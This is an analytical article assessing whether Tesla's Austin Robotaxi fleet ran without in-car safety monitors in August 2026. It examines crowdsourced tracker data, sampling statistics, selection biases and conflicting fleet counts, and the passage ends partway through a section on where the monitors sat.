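# Evidence that Tesla's Austin Robotaxis ran without supervision in August 2026

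## The August 2026 report and the service it described

On 20 August 2026 the technology news site Engadget reported that Tesla's self-driving ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, seemed to be carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, without a Tesla employee in any of its cars there. When Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in every car to step in if the driving went wrong, and some cars still had one well into 2026.

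Bonk (2026), writing for Engadget, hedged this claim in both the headline, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, and the article, which uses "appears" and "it looks like". Bonk also noted that the news came from The Verge, another technology site, rather than from Tesla, and Engadget added no observation of its own. The Verge's *Tesla Robotaxis appear to go fully unsupervised in Austin* is about as cautious, saying that the service "appears to have finally gone fully driverless". The Verge got its figures from Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website that logs Tesla's Robotaxi rides and cars. McKanna told The Verge that all 170 Austin rides the site had monitored over two weeks, in 54 different cars, ran with no Tesla employee aboard.

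The story lost some of its caution as it spread. The headline of The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* omits the word "appears". The article's first sentence includes it, but by the end the service simply "now runs with nobody aboard". The Chinese technology site IT之家 kept the doubt in its headline, *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), which translates roughly as "data show Tesla's Robotaxi may have achieved fully unsupervised operation in Austin". All four articles rely on what McKanna told The Verge, so they amount to one confirmation rather than four. Their only other evidence is a number of posts on Reddit and X by people who had recently ridden in the cars.

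### How Robotaxi works

To hail a Robotaxi, a customer opens the app on their phone, enters a destination inside the service area, checks the fare and waiting time, and confirms, according to *Robotaxi*, Tesla's page for riders. When the car arrives, the rider checks its license plate against the one in the app, gets in, fastens the seatbelt and taps "Start Ride". Outsiders also use the plates to tell one Tesla from another. During the trip, the rider can contact support or ask the car to pull over.

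In August 2026 the fleet consisted mainly of Model Ys, the electric SUV that Tesla also sells to private buyers. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, entered public service in Austin on 3 September, when Tesla put dozens of them on the streets (Fortune, 2026). The August claim is therefore about cars with controls that a person sitting within reach could have used.

The service began small, with at least ten cars at its opening on 22 June 2025, according to Dezeen's *Tesla launches robotaxi service in Austin with Model Y cars*. Only people Tesla had invited could ride, including a Tesla investor and a YouTuber who posted videos of their trips. They paid a flat $4.20, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* reported that the cars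 ran from 6 a.m. to midnight within a mapped boundary that excluded airports. By comparison, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 300 vehicles in Austin by April 2026 and covered 130 square miles for riders on the Uber app, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026).

Tesla calls the hardware and software that drive the car its automated driving system, or ADS. While engaged, the ADS steers, brakes and accelerates, and determines when to do each.

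The safety monitor is a Tesla employee who rides in the car and can stop it or take over. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, less than a month after the service opened, a monitor had to stop a Robotaxi at a rail crossing as a train approached.

A remote operator is a Tesla employee who helps from an office over a data link when the ADS or a rider requests it. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Ed Markey's office (2026), Tesla wrote that these employees can send the car guidance or change its path, and in rare cases may drive it remotely at low speed.

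For the first seven months, every Austin ride had a monitor in a front seat. On 22 January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first passenger rides without one. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as writing that only "a few" of the cars would run this way at first and that their share would grow over time. From then on, only some of the Austin cars had a monitor.

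People had been taking Tesla rides in Austin without a monitor since January, so the new claim in August was that all the cars ran without one. That is much harder to establish than the claim that some did. A video of an empty front seat proves that one ride had no monitor, but even many such videos don't prove that every other car on the road that week had none.

### Why outsiders had to infer it

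Tesla knows which of its cars carry employees and could have settled most of this by disclosing it. But it publishes no detailed data on the Robotaxi fleet and usually does not answer questions from the press, as The Next Web noted in its account of The Verge's story. Tesla's page for riders covers seat positions, music and the seven minutes a car will wait at the pickup point, but it gives neither the number of cars nor the share that carry a monitor.

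For most of the service's first year, outsiders could only estimate the size of the fleet. In January 2026, *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (Reid, 2026) put it at around 135 cars across Austin and the San Francisco area. The first official figure came four months later, from registration information that Tesla had to submit to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles under rules that took effect on 28 May 2026. *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that Tesla had 42 vehicles in the whole of Texas. The two figures cover different areas, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they show how unsure outsiders were of basic facts about the service. The registration count also does not show who was sitting in the cars.

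Tesla was similarly reticent in its letter to Senator Markey, who had asked seven companies how they use remote staff and how many work at each location. Tesla named its two centers, in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, but gave no headcount. It left other parts of the inquiry unanswered, saying the answers would reveal trade secrets. Companies may have good commercial reasons for withholding such information. But Waymo volunteered in its own reply to Markey that it operated more than 3,000 vehicles, so a company in this business can evidently tolerate disclosing its fleet size.

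Outsiders were left to ride in the cars, note the plates, record whether anyone from Tesla was inside, and pool the results. This is a reasonable way to check for monitors, because a monitor sits in a front seat and a passenger can hardly miss one. It provides much weaker evidence about anything that happens outside the car.

### The argument in four premises

Engadget's summary line for the article had the fleet "operating fully autonomously". To get there from a log of rides takes four premises, which the August articles mostly ran together:

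1. The logged rides had no safety monitor aboard.
2. The logged rides stand for the whole Austin fleet.
3. Nobody supervised the cars from a following car or a remote desk.
4. A service that meets 1 to 3 is "fully autonomous".

Which of these premises are needed depends on the wording of the claim. Tesla and the people who track its cars call a ride "unsupervised" when no safety monitor is in the car, whatever staff elsewhere may be doing. Under that definition, Engadget's headline about an unsupervised fleet requires only the first two premises, but "fully autonomously" requires all four. The two phrases appear a line apart in the article, and a casual reader would probably think they mean the same thing.

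Nearly all the evidence in the August report bears on the first premise. McKanna's count is direct evidence that the logged rides had no monitor, and the riders' posts on Reddit and X are consistent with it. Mistakes are possible, such as an app mislabeling a ride, but there would have to be many, all in the same direction, to make a mixed set of rides look like 170 out of 170 without a monitor.

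The evidence that the whole fleet ran without monitors was weaker than the evidence about the logged rides. McKanna told The Verge that "Austin has seemingly stopped supervised rides for a couple weeks now," and added that cars whose plates the site had earlier marked as supervised were now giving rides without a monitor. The change in those cars is stronger evidence than the total number of logged rides, because it would not have appeared if the log had only come to include more of the cars that never carried monitors. But the log included only rides that somebody happened to record, and the August report assumed, without showing it, that the unrecorded rides were alike. Taken literally, the claim about "the whole fleet" would be false if even one ride in those two weeks had a monitor. The looser claim that Tesla no longer routinely used monitors could be true despite a few exceptions, and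 it is more interesting.

The report had no positive evidence about supervision from outside the car. Following cars were a specific concern because they had been used before. Hurd reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that when Musk announced the first rides without monitors in January, the monitors were riding in Teslas that trailed the supposedly unaccompanied cars. A passenger's record of an empty front seat in August does not show whether another car was following.

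Remote desks are even harder to observe, and Bonk did add the caveat that people can sometimes drive these cars from a distance. Engadget had covered this before in *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*, which drew on Tesla's letter to Senator Ed Markey. Tesla wrote in the letter that its remote staff wait for requests and do not connect to cars at will. If so, they assist the cars without supervising them, which would support the third premise. But that is the company's description from March, and nobody outside Tesla could check it against the August rides. Remote assistance also becomes a more pressing issue as the monitors leave. In a report on the subject, Markey's office argues that a car with no safety driver needs far stricter safeguards at the remote desk than one with a human backup on board.

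The August report also relied on the fourth premise, which is about terminology. Usage was already inconsistent by then. The S&P Global headline from June 2025 described a "driverless" service "with safety monitors", while The Verge used "fully driverless" fourteen months later to mark the monitors' departure. Tesla went further in its letter to Markey, writing that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, even though every car had a monitor in it for seven months of that period. By Tesla's usage, the service was fully autonomous from its first day, and nothing that happened in August could have made it more so. A stricter usage that ruled out any remote human help would exclude Waymo too, since its cars also send questions to remote staff. Engadget's phrase presumably means something in between, but the article does not define it.

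## How the rides were recorded, and by whom

The claim that none of the 170 logged rides, in 54 cars, had a safety monitor comes from one website's records, as its creator described them. The Verge also reported that McKanna had seen a sharp increase in other cities, with roughly 30 driverless Teslas running in Dallas and Houston over the latest week. That figure is much less informative than the Austin count because it counts cars rather than rides and doesn't show how many cars with monitors were running there at the same time.

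### How Robotaxi Tracker works

Electrek (2025) interviewed McKanna in December 2025, when he was a 19-year-old engineering student at Texas A&M University. He had reverse-engineered Tesla's Robotaxi app, which let him track when rides were available, and his tracker had found 32 different Model Ys. The site has since become a database that covers Waymo as well as Tesla, and anyone with an account can add to it.

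Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*, last updated on 11 April 2026, explains how a car gets into the database. Someone who spots a Robotaxi signs in and submits the license plate, the car's colors, the area and at least one photo. An administrator checks that the plate has a valid format, that the photo looks authentic and that the car is not already listed. A misread plate could still get through and add a car that doesn't exist, though the photo makes this fairly unlikely. After approval, the site deletes the photo to protect the user's privacy, so nobody can later check the entry against it.

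Rides are a separate entry. To log one by hand, a rider picks the plate from the list of known cars, enters the distance and service area, and attaches at least one screenshot or photo. The date is optional and defaults to the current day, so someone catching up on a backlog could shift an old ride into the two weeks that McKanna counted. Administrators check that the distance is reasonable and that the picture supports the entry, but the rules do not require a picture of the front seats.

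By August most of the data was no longer entered by hand. According to The Next Web, the tracker draws mainly on app users who log their rides automatically, along with other crowdsourced and public information. Robotaxi Tracker's home page calls the feature "Auto-Sync Rides". Automatic logging should reduce wrong dates and mistyped distances. It should also reduce selective reporting, because riders who switch it on contribute their uneventful rides as well as the ones worth posting about. But neither the home page nor *Methodology* explains what data the feature uses, or how it could detect an employee in the front seat.

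Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in February that the site also uses AI to analyze eyewitness reports from social platforms. Such software can mistake an old clip for a new one, or count a ride twice if the rider both posts about it and syncs it. *Methodology* does not mention this step, so it is hard to tell how much the August figures depended on it.

Contributors are volunteers. According to its listing in Apple's App Store, Robotaxi Tracker rewards them with leaderboard places and badges for the cars they discover and the trips and miles they log. These rewards give them a reason to pad their totals but not to hide a monitor's presence, though a devoted Tesla fan might do that for other reasons.

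The site also estimates the number of cars and their mileage without relying on sightings. To estimate the number of cars, it collects the waiting times Tesla quotes at fixed points in the service area and converts each into a radius within which there should be a car. The upper bound is the smallest number of cars, placed at the sampled points, that could reach every point. The lower bound is the largest number of points of which no two could share a car. The estimate is the geometric mean of the two bounds, so bounds of 4 and 9 cars would give 6. For mileage, the site fits a curve to totals that Tesla has announced, such as 650,000 paid miles by 28 January 2026, so the curve is not an independent check on Tesla. Neither waiting times nor mileage totals show who is sitting in the car, so these estimates do not help with the August claim.

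### How a car gets the label "unsupervised"

*Methodology* lists what a rider submits for each trip and what the site keeps for each vehicle, and neither list has an entry for a safety monitor. Release notes in an early 2026 App Store listing for Robotaxi Tracker announced a new badge for unsupervised passenger vehicles and a way to filter for them. The site therefore attaches the unsupervised label to the car, which it identifies by its plate. McKanna's remark in August about plates the site had earlier marked as supervised is consistent with this.

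If the August count worked the same way, a ride counted as unsupervised because it took place in a car with the badge. The 170 rides would then represent fewer than 170 separate observations of empty front seats. There were about three rides per car, and in the worst case only one rider checked each car and its other rides were labeled unsupervised on that basis. McKanna's new sources may instead have given the status of every ride separately. None of the August articles explains which method the count used.

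Labels like this go out of date. In March 2026, TeslaMagz's *Rider reports Tesla robotaxi with no safety monitor in Austin* (2026) described a trip with nobody in front in a car that "the app" had labeled as supervised. The article relies on one rider's account and does not make clear whether this was Tesla's app or the tracker's, but it illustrates a mistake one would expect while Tesla was removing monitors, where the label stays the same after the employee leaves the car. A stale "supervised" label on even one logged ride would have lowered McKanna's result below 170 out of 170.

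The opposite mistake is more worrying. If Tesla put an employee back into a car that already had the unsupervised badge, the site would keep counting its rides as unsupervised until somebody reported the change. Tesla had pulled back before. Electrek (2026) reported that the unsupervised cars disappeared from the tracker within a week of their announcement in January. So a few of the 54 cars could have carried a monitor for a day or two in August without affecting the count. This would undermine the result only if it happened often and the riders who met those monitors did not report them.

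### The revision from 28 cars

A week before The Verge's story, Robotaxi Tracker showed 28 active unsupervised cars across six markets in Texas and Florida. McKanna then identified 54 in Austin alone. He said some of the site's metrics had been lagging, and that when he revised its sources he found more cars running without monitors than it had shown. The number kept climbing after the story appeared. Ro (2026), in *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch*, put it at more than 150 on 23 August and reported that McKanna attributed the spike to how the site collects data.

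Much of the increase, then, came from better counting. The two figures probably also cover different periods. Other reports of the tracker's active count use seven days, while the count of 54 covers fourteen, and a longer period picks up more cars even if the fleet stays the same. The difference between 28 and 54 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the fleet grew in a week. Older numbers were also still circulating. The Next Web's article gives the figure of 54 but also repeats a report that the Austin fleet had shrunk to around 17.

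Better counting does not explain the absence of monitors so easily. Improved sources should turn up more cars both with and without monitors, unless the new sources happen to favor the cars without. A longer list also cannot explain the change in cars that the site had earlier marked as supervised. The lag does put the date in doubt. If a label was two months out of date, the car may have lost its monitor in June without the site recording it until August.

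Earlier figures from the tracker suggest that most of the monitors were gone by then. In May, Carscoops (2026) reported 20 unsupervised cars over seven days, 14 of them in Austin. Tesla's active fleet that week was 34 cars, but that included California, where state rules did not allow unsupervised rides. In the first week of June, Tesla announced through its Robotaxi account that unsupervised cars were available throughout the Austin service area. A few days later, Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision* (2026) reported that only three of the 25 cars the tracker was logging still had a monitor.

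By those numbers, Tesla had already removed most of the monitors, and McKanna saw the last few disappear in August. That makes the finding less dramatic and easier to believe. The June count came from the site before McKanna corrected it, however, so more cars may have had monitors in June than it showed.

### McKanna's internship at Tesla

McKanna had spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's Robotaxi team. Internet Info Agency had reported in February that he got the internship after building the tracker. The Next Web mentioned the internship near the top of its article, and IT之家 mentioned it in passing. Bonk left it out of the Engadget article and wrote that the news "isn't coming from Musk or anyone from Tesla, which gives it more credence".

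Bonk was right that Tesla benefits from the claim and that an outsider's count is better evidence than the company's word. But the person who did this count had just worked for the team that runs the cars. He may have hoped for a job there. He presumably also owed Tesla confidentiality, which would have made it awkward to use what he had learned there to contradict the company. It is equally possible that he knew from his work there that the monitors had gone, and so was better informed than any other outsider. However, he spoke to The Verge about his site's data and did not claim inside knowledge.

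The internship does not show that he distorted the figures, and the tracker's output over the year makes it unlikely that he did so routinely. Someone trying to make Tesla look good could have avoided most of the unfavorable headlines that came from his data. In December 2025, Electrek used the data to argue that Tesla was barely operating in Austin. After news of the internship came out, the site's counts still led to stories about a small and shrinking fleet, and the figure of 28 stood until August. A month after The Verge's report, Lambert (2026) used the same site in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* to show that activity had collapsed once visitors for the Cybercab launch left town.

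The August revision deserves more suspicion than the site as a whole. McKanna changed the sources himself, the new numbers made Tesla look better, and the articles don't name the old sources or the new ones. The April version of *Methodology* predates the change, so it doesn't explain it. If McKanna published the plate, the date and the basis for the label for each of the 170 rides, other people could check the result in an afternoon. Until then, readers have to rely largely on the word of a recent Tesla intern. That justifies giving the revision less weight, but probably only slightly less, because riders were reporting the same thing.

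### What riders saw

The riders' posts on Reddit and X support McKanna's account, but they aren't fully independent of the tracker. If the site's software takes data from eyewitness posts, some of the posts that seem to confirm the tracker's data may be among its sources.

Bonk's article includes one post from X, dated 18 August, in which Abhimanyu Yadav reported a new Robotaxi license plate in Austin and called it "the 94th unsupervised one". This need not conflict with McKanna's figure of 54, which covers only the cars that gave logged rides within two weeks. Yadav seems to have been keeping a running total of plates, which doesn't fall when Tesla retires or parks a car. It is unclear from the post whether the numbering was Yadav's own or came from the tracker. The post suggests that Tesla was still adding cars without monitors just before the story appeared. It is not evidence that the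 cars with monitors had gone, since someone collecting unsupervised plates has no reason to post the others.

A ride that went wrong provides better evidence. On 18 August, according to The Next Web, Electrek reported on a video by an Austin rider whose car crept up to a line of plastic posts, backed off, and then drove through them with nobody behind the wheel. Reddit users recognized a building in the video, found the exact corner, and used Street View to show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024. Strangers could therefore check where this ride took place, which they cannot do for a log entry, and the video was unlikely to be advertising for Tesla. It does not show whether a remote operator had approved the maneuver.

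A passenger can see both front seats for the whole trip, and so can tell whether a monitor is in the car better than someone on the sidewalk who glimpses an empty driver's seat. Both seats matter because Tesla has put monitors in each. Gizmodo reported that the company moved them from the passenger seat to the driver's seat in September 2025.

Riders have also been willing to publish results that embarrass Tesla. Five days after Musk announced the first rides without monitors in January, a rider named Moss had taken 42 Robotaxi trips and found a supervisor behind the wheel every time, according to Gizmodo. A few such reports from August would have refuted McKanna, but Bonk, The Next Web and IT之家 mention none. The lack of reports gives McKanna only limited support, because monitors had been a normal sight in these cars for most of the service's existence and a rider might not have bothered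 to post about one.

### The misread video of December 2025

An accurate video of empty front seats can still lead to a false story. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis Start Offering Unsupervised Rides in Austin* reported in December 2025 that Tesla had started offering the public rides with nobody in the front seats. Its main example was a video by Phil Duan, whom the article called a "Tesla enthusiast". Duan's own post described the trip only as "unsupervised FSD testing", referring to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software.

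Duan was probably a Tesla engineer. The profile *Phil Duan* on The Org, a website that publishes company organization charts, lists someone of that name as a principal software engineer on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and as head of its data and perception team. The identification depends on the name, but the wording of the post fits a Tesla engineer riding along on a test much better than it fits a customer.

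Later reporting is also consistent with this. Electrek wrote in January that the 2025 rides without monitors had been employee tests and internal rides, and that paying customers still had a monitor. Teslarati (2026) likewise described internal tests in which several employees showed themselves riding alone. Tesla North in effect withdrew its own story on 22 January, when its *Tesla’s Robotaxi Is Now Publicly Driving With Nobody Inside* (2026) reported that the public could now hail a ride without a monitor "for the first time".

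Tesla North identified the rider who supplied the January evidence, who posts as TSLA99T, as a former Tesla AI engineer. A Bloomberg report published the same day describes the author of the video Musk shared in the same way. Gizmodo could not tell whether TSLA99T was claiming to have ridden as a paying customer.

In December, Tesla North was wrong about the passenger and the purpose of the trip. Robotaxi Tracker tries to avoid this kind of error by classing cars that run without safety drivers before a public launch as test vehicles and leaving them out of its main count. But administrators have to judge this from markings on the car or from sources they consider reliable, and the trip form described in *Methodology* has no field for whether the rider works for Tesla.

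Some of the 170 rides in August could therefore have been employees' trips. An employee riding only as a passenger would not be a monitor. If such trips made up a large part of the log, it would be weaker evidence about ordinary customers, though by August Tesla had been offering the public rides without monitors for seven months.

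## Whether the logged rides speak for the whole fleet

Even if all 170 entries are correct, they leave out other rides Tesla gave in Austin during those two weeks, and nobody outside the company knows how many. According to Robotaxi Tracker, its own vehicle counts may be far below the real number.

The logged rides are almost certainly not a random sample of all Austin rides, but assuming at first that they are shows the most that a log of this size could prove. Neither McKanna nor The Verge made the calculations below, which start from McKanna's totals of 170 rides and 54 cars and use some invented fleets for illustration.

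### The best case: a random sample

If a share p of all Austin rides had a monitor, a ride picked at random would have a 1 − p chance of having none, and the chance that 170 independently picked rides all had none would be (1 − p)^170. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/170), or about 1.7%. If the true share were higher, a random sample of 170 rides would include at least one with a monitor more than 95% of the time.

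This limit is low, but it still allows for some rides with a monitor. If each of the 54 cars gave five rides a day, which is only a guess, the fleet gave 3,780 rides in the fortnight, and up to 1.7% of them, or about 65, could have had a monitor.

The limit is also too low, because it treats each ride as a separate check. A monitor presumably stays with a car for a whole shift, so three rides in the same car on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one. Counting each car once gives 54 checks instead of 170. The same formula then gives 1 − 0.05^(1/54), so up to about 5.4% of the cars could have had a monitor.

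Even the looser limit is well below the tracker's earlier figures. Of the 34 Teslas active in late May, nine were in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows*. Subtracting the 20 unsupervised cars as well leaves five, presumably Austin cars with monitors. By early June, three of the 25 cars in the tracker's log still had a monitor, or 12%. If 12% of rides had still had a monitor in August, a random sample of 170 would have included about 20 of them, and the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a billion. So either Tesla had nearly stopped using monitors, or the log was systematically missing the rides that had them.

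### How many cars the log missed

The number of repeat rides in the same cars gives a rough idea of how many cars nobody logged. If 170 rides had involved only ten cars, there would probably be few others, but if every ride had been in a different car, the fleet would have to be very large.

To put a number on this, assume N cars that are all equally likely to give any logged ride. A particular car misses one ride with a chance of 1 − 1/N, and misses all 170 with a chance of (1 − 1/N)^170. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that the car appears in the log at least once. Multiplying by N gives the number of different cars one would expect to find there:

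N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^170)

This comes to 54 when N is about 57. On that assumption, the log covers nearly the whole fleet and missed only about three cars. The 5.4% limit would then be too high, because it was calculated as if the 54 cars came from a very large fleet. If two of the 57 cars had monitors, the chance that both were among the three the log missed would be about 0.2%.

But Tesla almost certainly did not use its cars equally. Some would have spent days charging or under repair, and some may have joined the service halfway through the fortnight. With uneven use, busy cars appear in the log repeatedly and quiet ones are missed, so 54 different cars imply a larger fleet than they would if use were equal. About 57 is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

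The difference could be large. In a fleet of 100 cars, for example, 40 busy ones might give 90% of the rides and the other 60 the remaining 10%. A log of 170 rides from this fleet would also contain 54 different cars on average. If ten of the 60 less busy cars had monitors, they would together give fewer than 2% of the rides, and there would be about a 6% chance that none of those rides appeared in the log. So McKanna's result does not quite rule out, at the 95% level, a fleet in which a tenth of the cars still had a monitor.

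McKanna could narrow this down by publishing how many of the 54 cars appear only once. Eight or nine such cars would fit the fleet of 57 equally used cars, and about 16 would fit the fleet of 100.

### Who logs rides, and which cars they get

Selection is a bigger problem than sample size, because logging more rides chosen the same way doesn't remove the bias. For example, all 42 of Moss's trips in January had a supervisor, but if Tesla's announcement of the first rides without one was true, it would have been wrong to conclude that every Austin car had one.

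An enthusiast who wants a car without a monitor can look up the plate on the tracker before the car arrives, cancel and try again. This would keep monitored rides out of the log. Tesla's records of canceled requests would show whether this happened.

For the last few days of the fortnight, though, riders had a reason to take whatever car came. From the evening of 17 August, each completed ride earned an entry in Tesla's prize draw for places at the Cybercab launch, with no limit on entries. Canceled rides earned nothing, and the terms did not distinguish between cars with and without a monitor.

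The draw also encouraged a few keen people to ride a lot, so the log's 170 entries may come from far fewer riders than that number suggests. This matters if the same rider tends to get the same kind of car. In the extreme case, where all of one person's rides amount to a single check, a log from 20 riders would give a 95% limit of about 14%. A fleet with monitors on 12% of its rides would then produce a clean log about 8% of the time. None of the August articles gives the number of riders, which would probably be more useful than another hundred rides.

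Collectors competing for places on Robotaxi Tracker's leaderboard may also skew the log toward unsupervised cars. They want new plates, so they have little interest in the older Austin cars, which are the most likely to have had monitors. But they probably ride in a wider range of cars than ordinary customers do, so the log covers more of the fleet. The order in which each user logged their plates would show which effect was stronger.

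According to Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026), the cars without monitors covered only part of the Austin service area until June. A log from people who lived inside that smaller zone would have exaggerated the share of rides without monitors. The June expansion removed that bias, but Tesla may still have kept a few monitors for outlying districts, or for late at night, since the service has run around the clock since December 2025. If most loggers live near the center and ride during the day, they would miss those cars. If Tesla instead kept its last monitors for the busiest streets, loggers there would have met more of them than the average customer. Pickup points and times would settle this. The tracker's form for manual entries doesn't collect either, though automatically synced rides may include both.

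Tesla chooses which car to send, so it could also have skewed the log deliberately. Sending cars without monitors to well-known fans would make the service look more advanced than it was. There is no evidence that Tesla did this in August, but it could not be detected from the log. People with new accounts and no public following could test for it by ordering cars from the same street corners as the regular loggers. Tesla may also have put employees in some cars for ordinary reasons, such as heavy rain or a difficult route. If the fortnight was dry, or the loggers mostly took easy trips, rides in those harder conditions would be missing from the log. Comparing the dates with weather records and the routes with a map would show whether the log covered them.

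Most of these biases would leave too few monitored rides in the log. But the tracker's users presumably had much the same habits in May and June, when they did record cars with monitors. A steady bias could hide some monitored rides, but it can't explain why they disappeared between June and August. The obvious explanation is that Tesla changed its practice, but McKanna also revised his sources that month, which could have changed the data. He could test this by applying the new sources to the June rides. If they show monitors in June but not in August, Tesla's practice changed.

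### Why the fleet counts disagree

Sources in the second half of August put the unsupervised fleet at 17 cars, two dozen, 28, 54 or 94. Most of these figures trace back to Robotaxi Tracker, and they differ largely because they count different things. For example, a car that gave a ride on 7 August and then went in for repairs would be included in a count of cars active in the fortnight to 20 August and in a count of all cars ever seen, but not in a count for the final week.

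The report of a drop from about 25 cars to 17, which The Next Web repeated in August, probably comes from mixing two of these measures. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* reported at the end of April that the tracker had verified 25 unsupervised cars since the start, 19 of them in Austin, but that only about 17 had been active in the previous seven days. The matching numbers could be a coincidence, but more likely somebody read two figures from the same day in April as a decline. Both figures included cars in Dallas and Houston.

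Electrek made a similar comparison in May, when it reported that the fleet had shrunk from 25 to 20. The 25 was the cumulative count and the 20 was a seven-day count. The seven-day count had risen slightly, from 17 to 20. But the May article also describes a chart in which the unsupervised fleet peaked in late March or early April, so the fleet may have shrunk from an earlier high.

Between those two reports, the tracker showed a much larger number. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) found 39 unsupervised cars on it in mid-May, 27 of them in Austin. EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) treated 39 as a peak and the 20 cars of late May as the new level. Sherwood News' *The number of Tesla Robotaxis on the road has been going down* reported that the Texas fleet fell from around 40 to about 30. EVXL and Sherwood News used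 the same tracker, and their figures probably differ because they checked it on different days or counted over different periods.

The June figure of "about 20" cars needs a similar correction. Electrek presented it as the size of the fleet serving the enlarged Austin area, but a week earlier only 14 of the tracker's 20 active cars were in Austin.

Two days before The Verge's story, Electrek wrote that the fleet was smaller than when Tesla removed the monitors in January. That could be true of all the Austin cars together, but hardly of the cars without monitors, because Electrek itself reported in April that there were fewer than ten of those in January.

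Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*, published on 24 August, still put the unsupervised fleet at "roughly two dozen", four days after McKanna's figure of 54 for Austin alone. Electrek had probably not yet taken the revision into account. The article describes its number as the 20 to 30 cars operating at any given moment across all markets, and adds that Tesla had deployed many more. But it also says that the number peaked at around 25 in the spring, which was the cumulative total, and the range of 20 to 30 fits the site's count of 28 from before the revision. If the number were a count of cars at one moment, it would be compatible with 54, because fewer cars are on the road at one moment than are used over two weeks. The gap can be wide. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* reported in late 2025 that perhaps five of the 34 cars then known in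 Austin were available or in use at any time.

| Date in 2026 | Cars | Where | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 25 | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Unsupervised cars ever verified | Electrek |
| Late April | about 17 | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Unsupervised cars active in seven days | Electrek |
| Late May | 20 | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Unsupervised cars active in seven days | Electrek |
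| Mid-August | 28 | Six markets | Active unsupervised cars, before the revision | Bonk |
| 18 August | 94 | Austin | Unsupervised plates ever seen, apparently | Post in Bonk |
| 20 August | 54 | Austin | Cars in the logged rides of two weeks | The Verge |
| 24 August | 20 to 30 | All markets | Cars operating at one moment, by Electrek's description | Electrek |
| 22 September | 8 | Austin | Cars active in seven days | Lambert |

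The length of the period explains only part of the gap between 28 and 54. If 57 cars were used equally and half as many rides were logged, about 44 different cars should appear in a week. That is well above 28, even though the count of 28 covered six markets. The rest of the gap must come from the revised sources or from cars Tesla had added.

The 94 plates can't all have been in regular use. If 94 cars had shared the work equally, the 170 logged rides would have involved about 79 of them. Only 54 appear in the log, so many of the other 40 must have been parked, retired, sent to another city or used very little.

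All these counts also depend on how many people log their rides. Lambert reported that the weekly Austin count stayed between 20 and 40 for most of the year, passed 100 around the Cybercab launch in early September, and was down to eight by 22 September. But ride videos also became much rarer at that time, and people who film their rides are likely to log them too. In a fleet of 100 equally used cars, eight or nine logged rides in a week would produce a count of eight, while 170 would produce a count of about 82. The count could therefore fall by 90% without Tesla removing any cars from service. Over 30 days, the tracker's users had seen 179 of the cars that Tesla had registered in Texas.

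The tracker is therefore a poor measure of how fast the fleet grew or shrank. The share of rides with a monitor is more reliable. Twice as many loggers will find more cars, but there is no obvious reason for that share to change unless the new loggers ride in different places or pick their cars differently.

### Rides with monitors and cars with monitors

The log is strong evidence that public rides with a monitor had become rare in Austin by mid-August, or had stopped. Selection bias could have kept some monitored rides out of the log, but it could have kept all of them out only if it was severe and had arisen since June.

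The case that every car ran unsupervised is weaker, because cars that give few rides barely affect the log. In May, CleanTechnica reported that the tracker listed 48 cars giving rides in Austin, 27 of them unsupervised, so the other 21 presumably had monitors. Knowing how many of those 21 were among the cars that McKanna found had switched could strengthen the case, but the August articles do not report it. If nearly all 21 plates are among his 54 cars, Tesla had converted almost its entire older fleet. If only three or four are, Tesla may have parked the others, or they may still have carried monitors on rides that nobody logged.

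## Safety monitors in the car and staff in following cars

Even if the front seats were empty, Tesla may have had somebody in another car nearby doing the safety monitor's job. The significance of that would depend on what the job was, and accounts of it differ even on where the monitor sat.

### The monitor's seat and controls

When the service opened in June 2025, monitors sat in the front passenger seat at all times. Fortune (2025) reported this from the first day but could not tell what control the monitors had over the car. In a video from the first few days, a Robotaxi pulling over to drop off Dave Lee, a Tesla investor, failed to recognize that a UPS truck was reversing into the same spot. The monitor tapped a "Stop In Lane" button on the touchscreen and the car stopped, according to Futurism. Torque News reported that monitors also kept a finger near the button that opens the door,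 which led people to assume that Tesla had turned it into an emergency brake.

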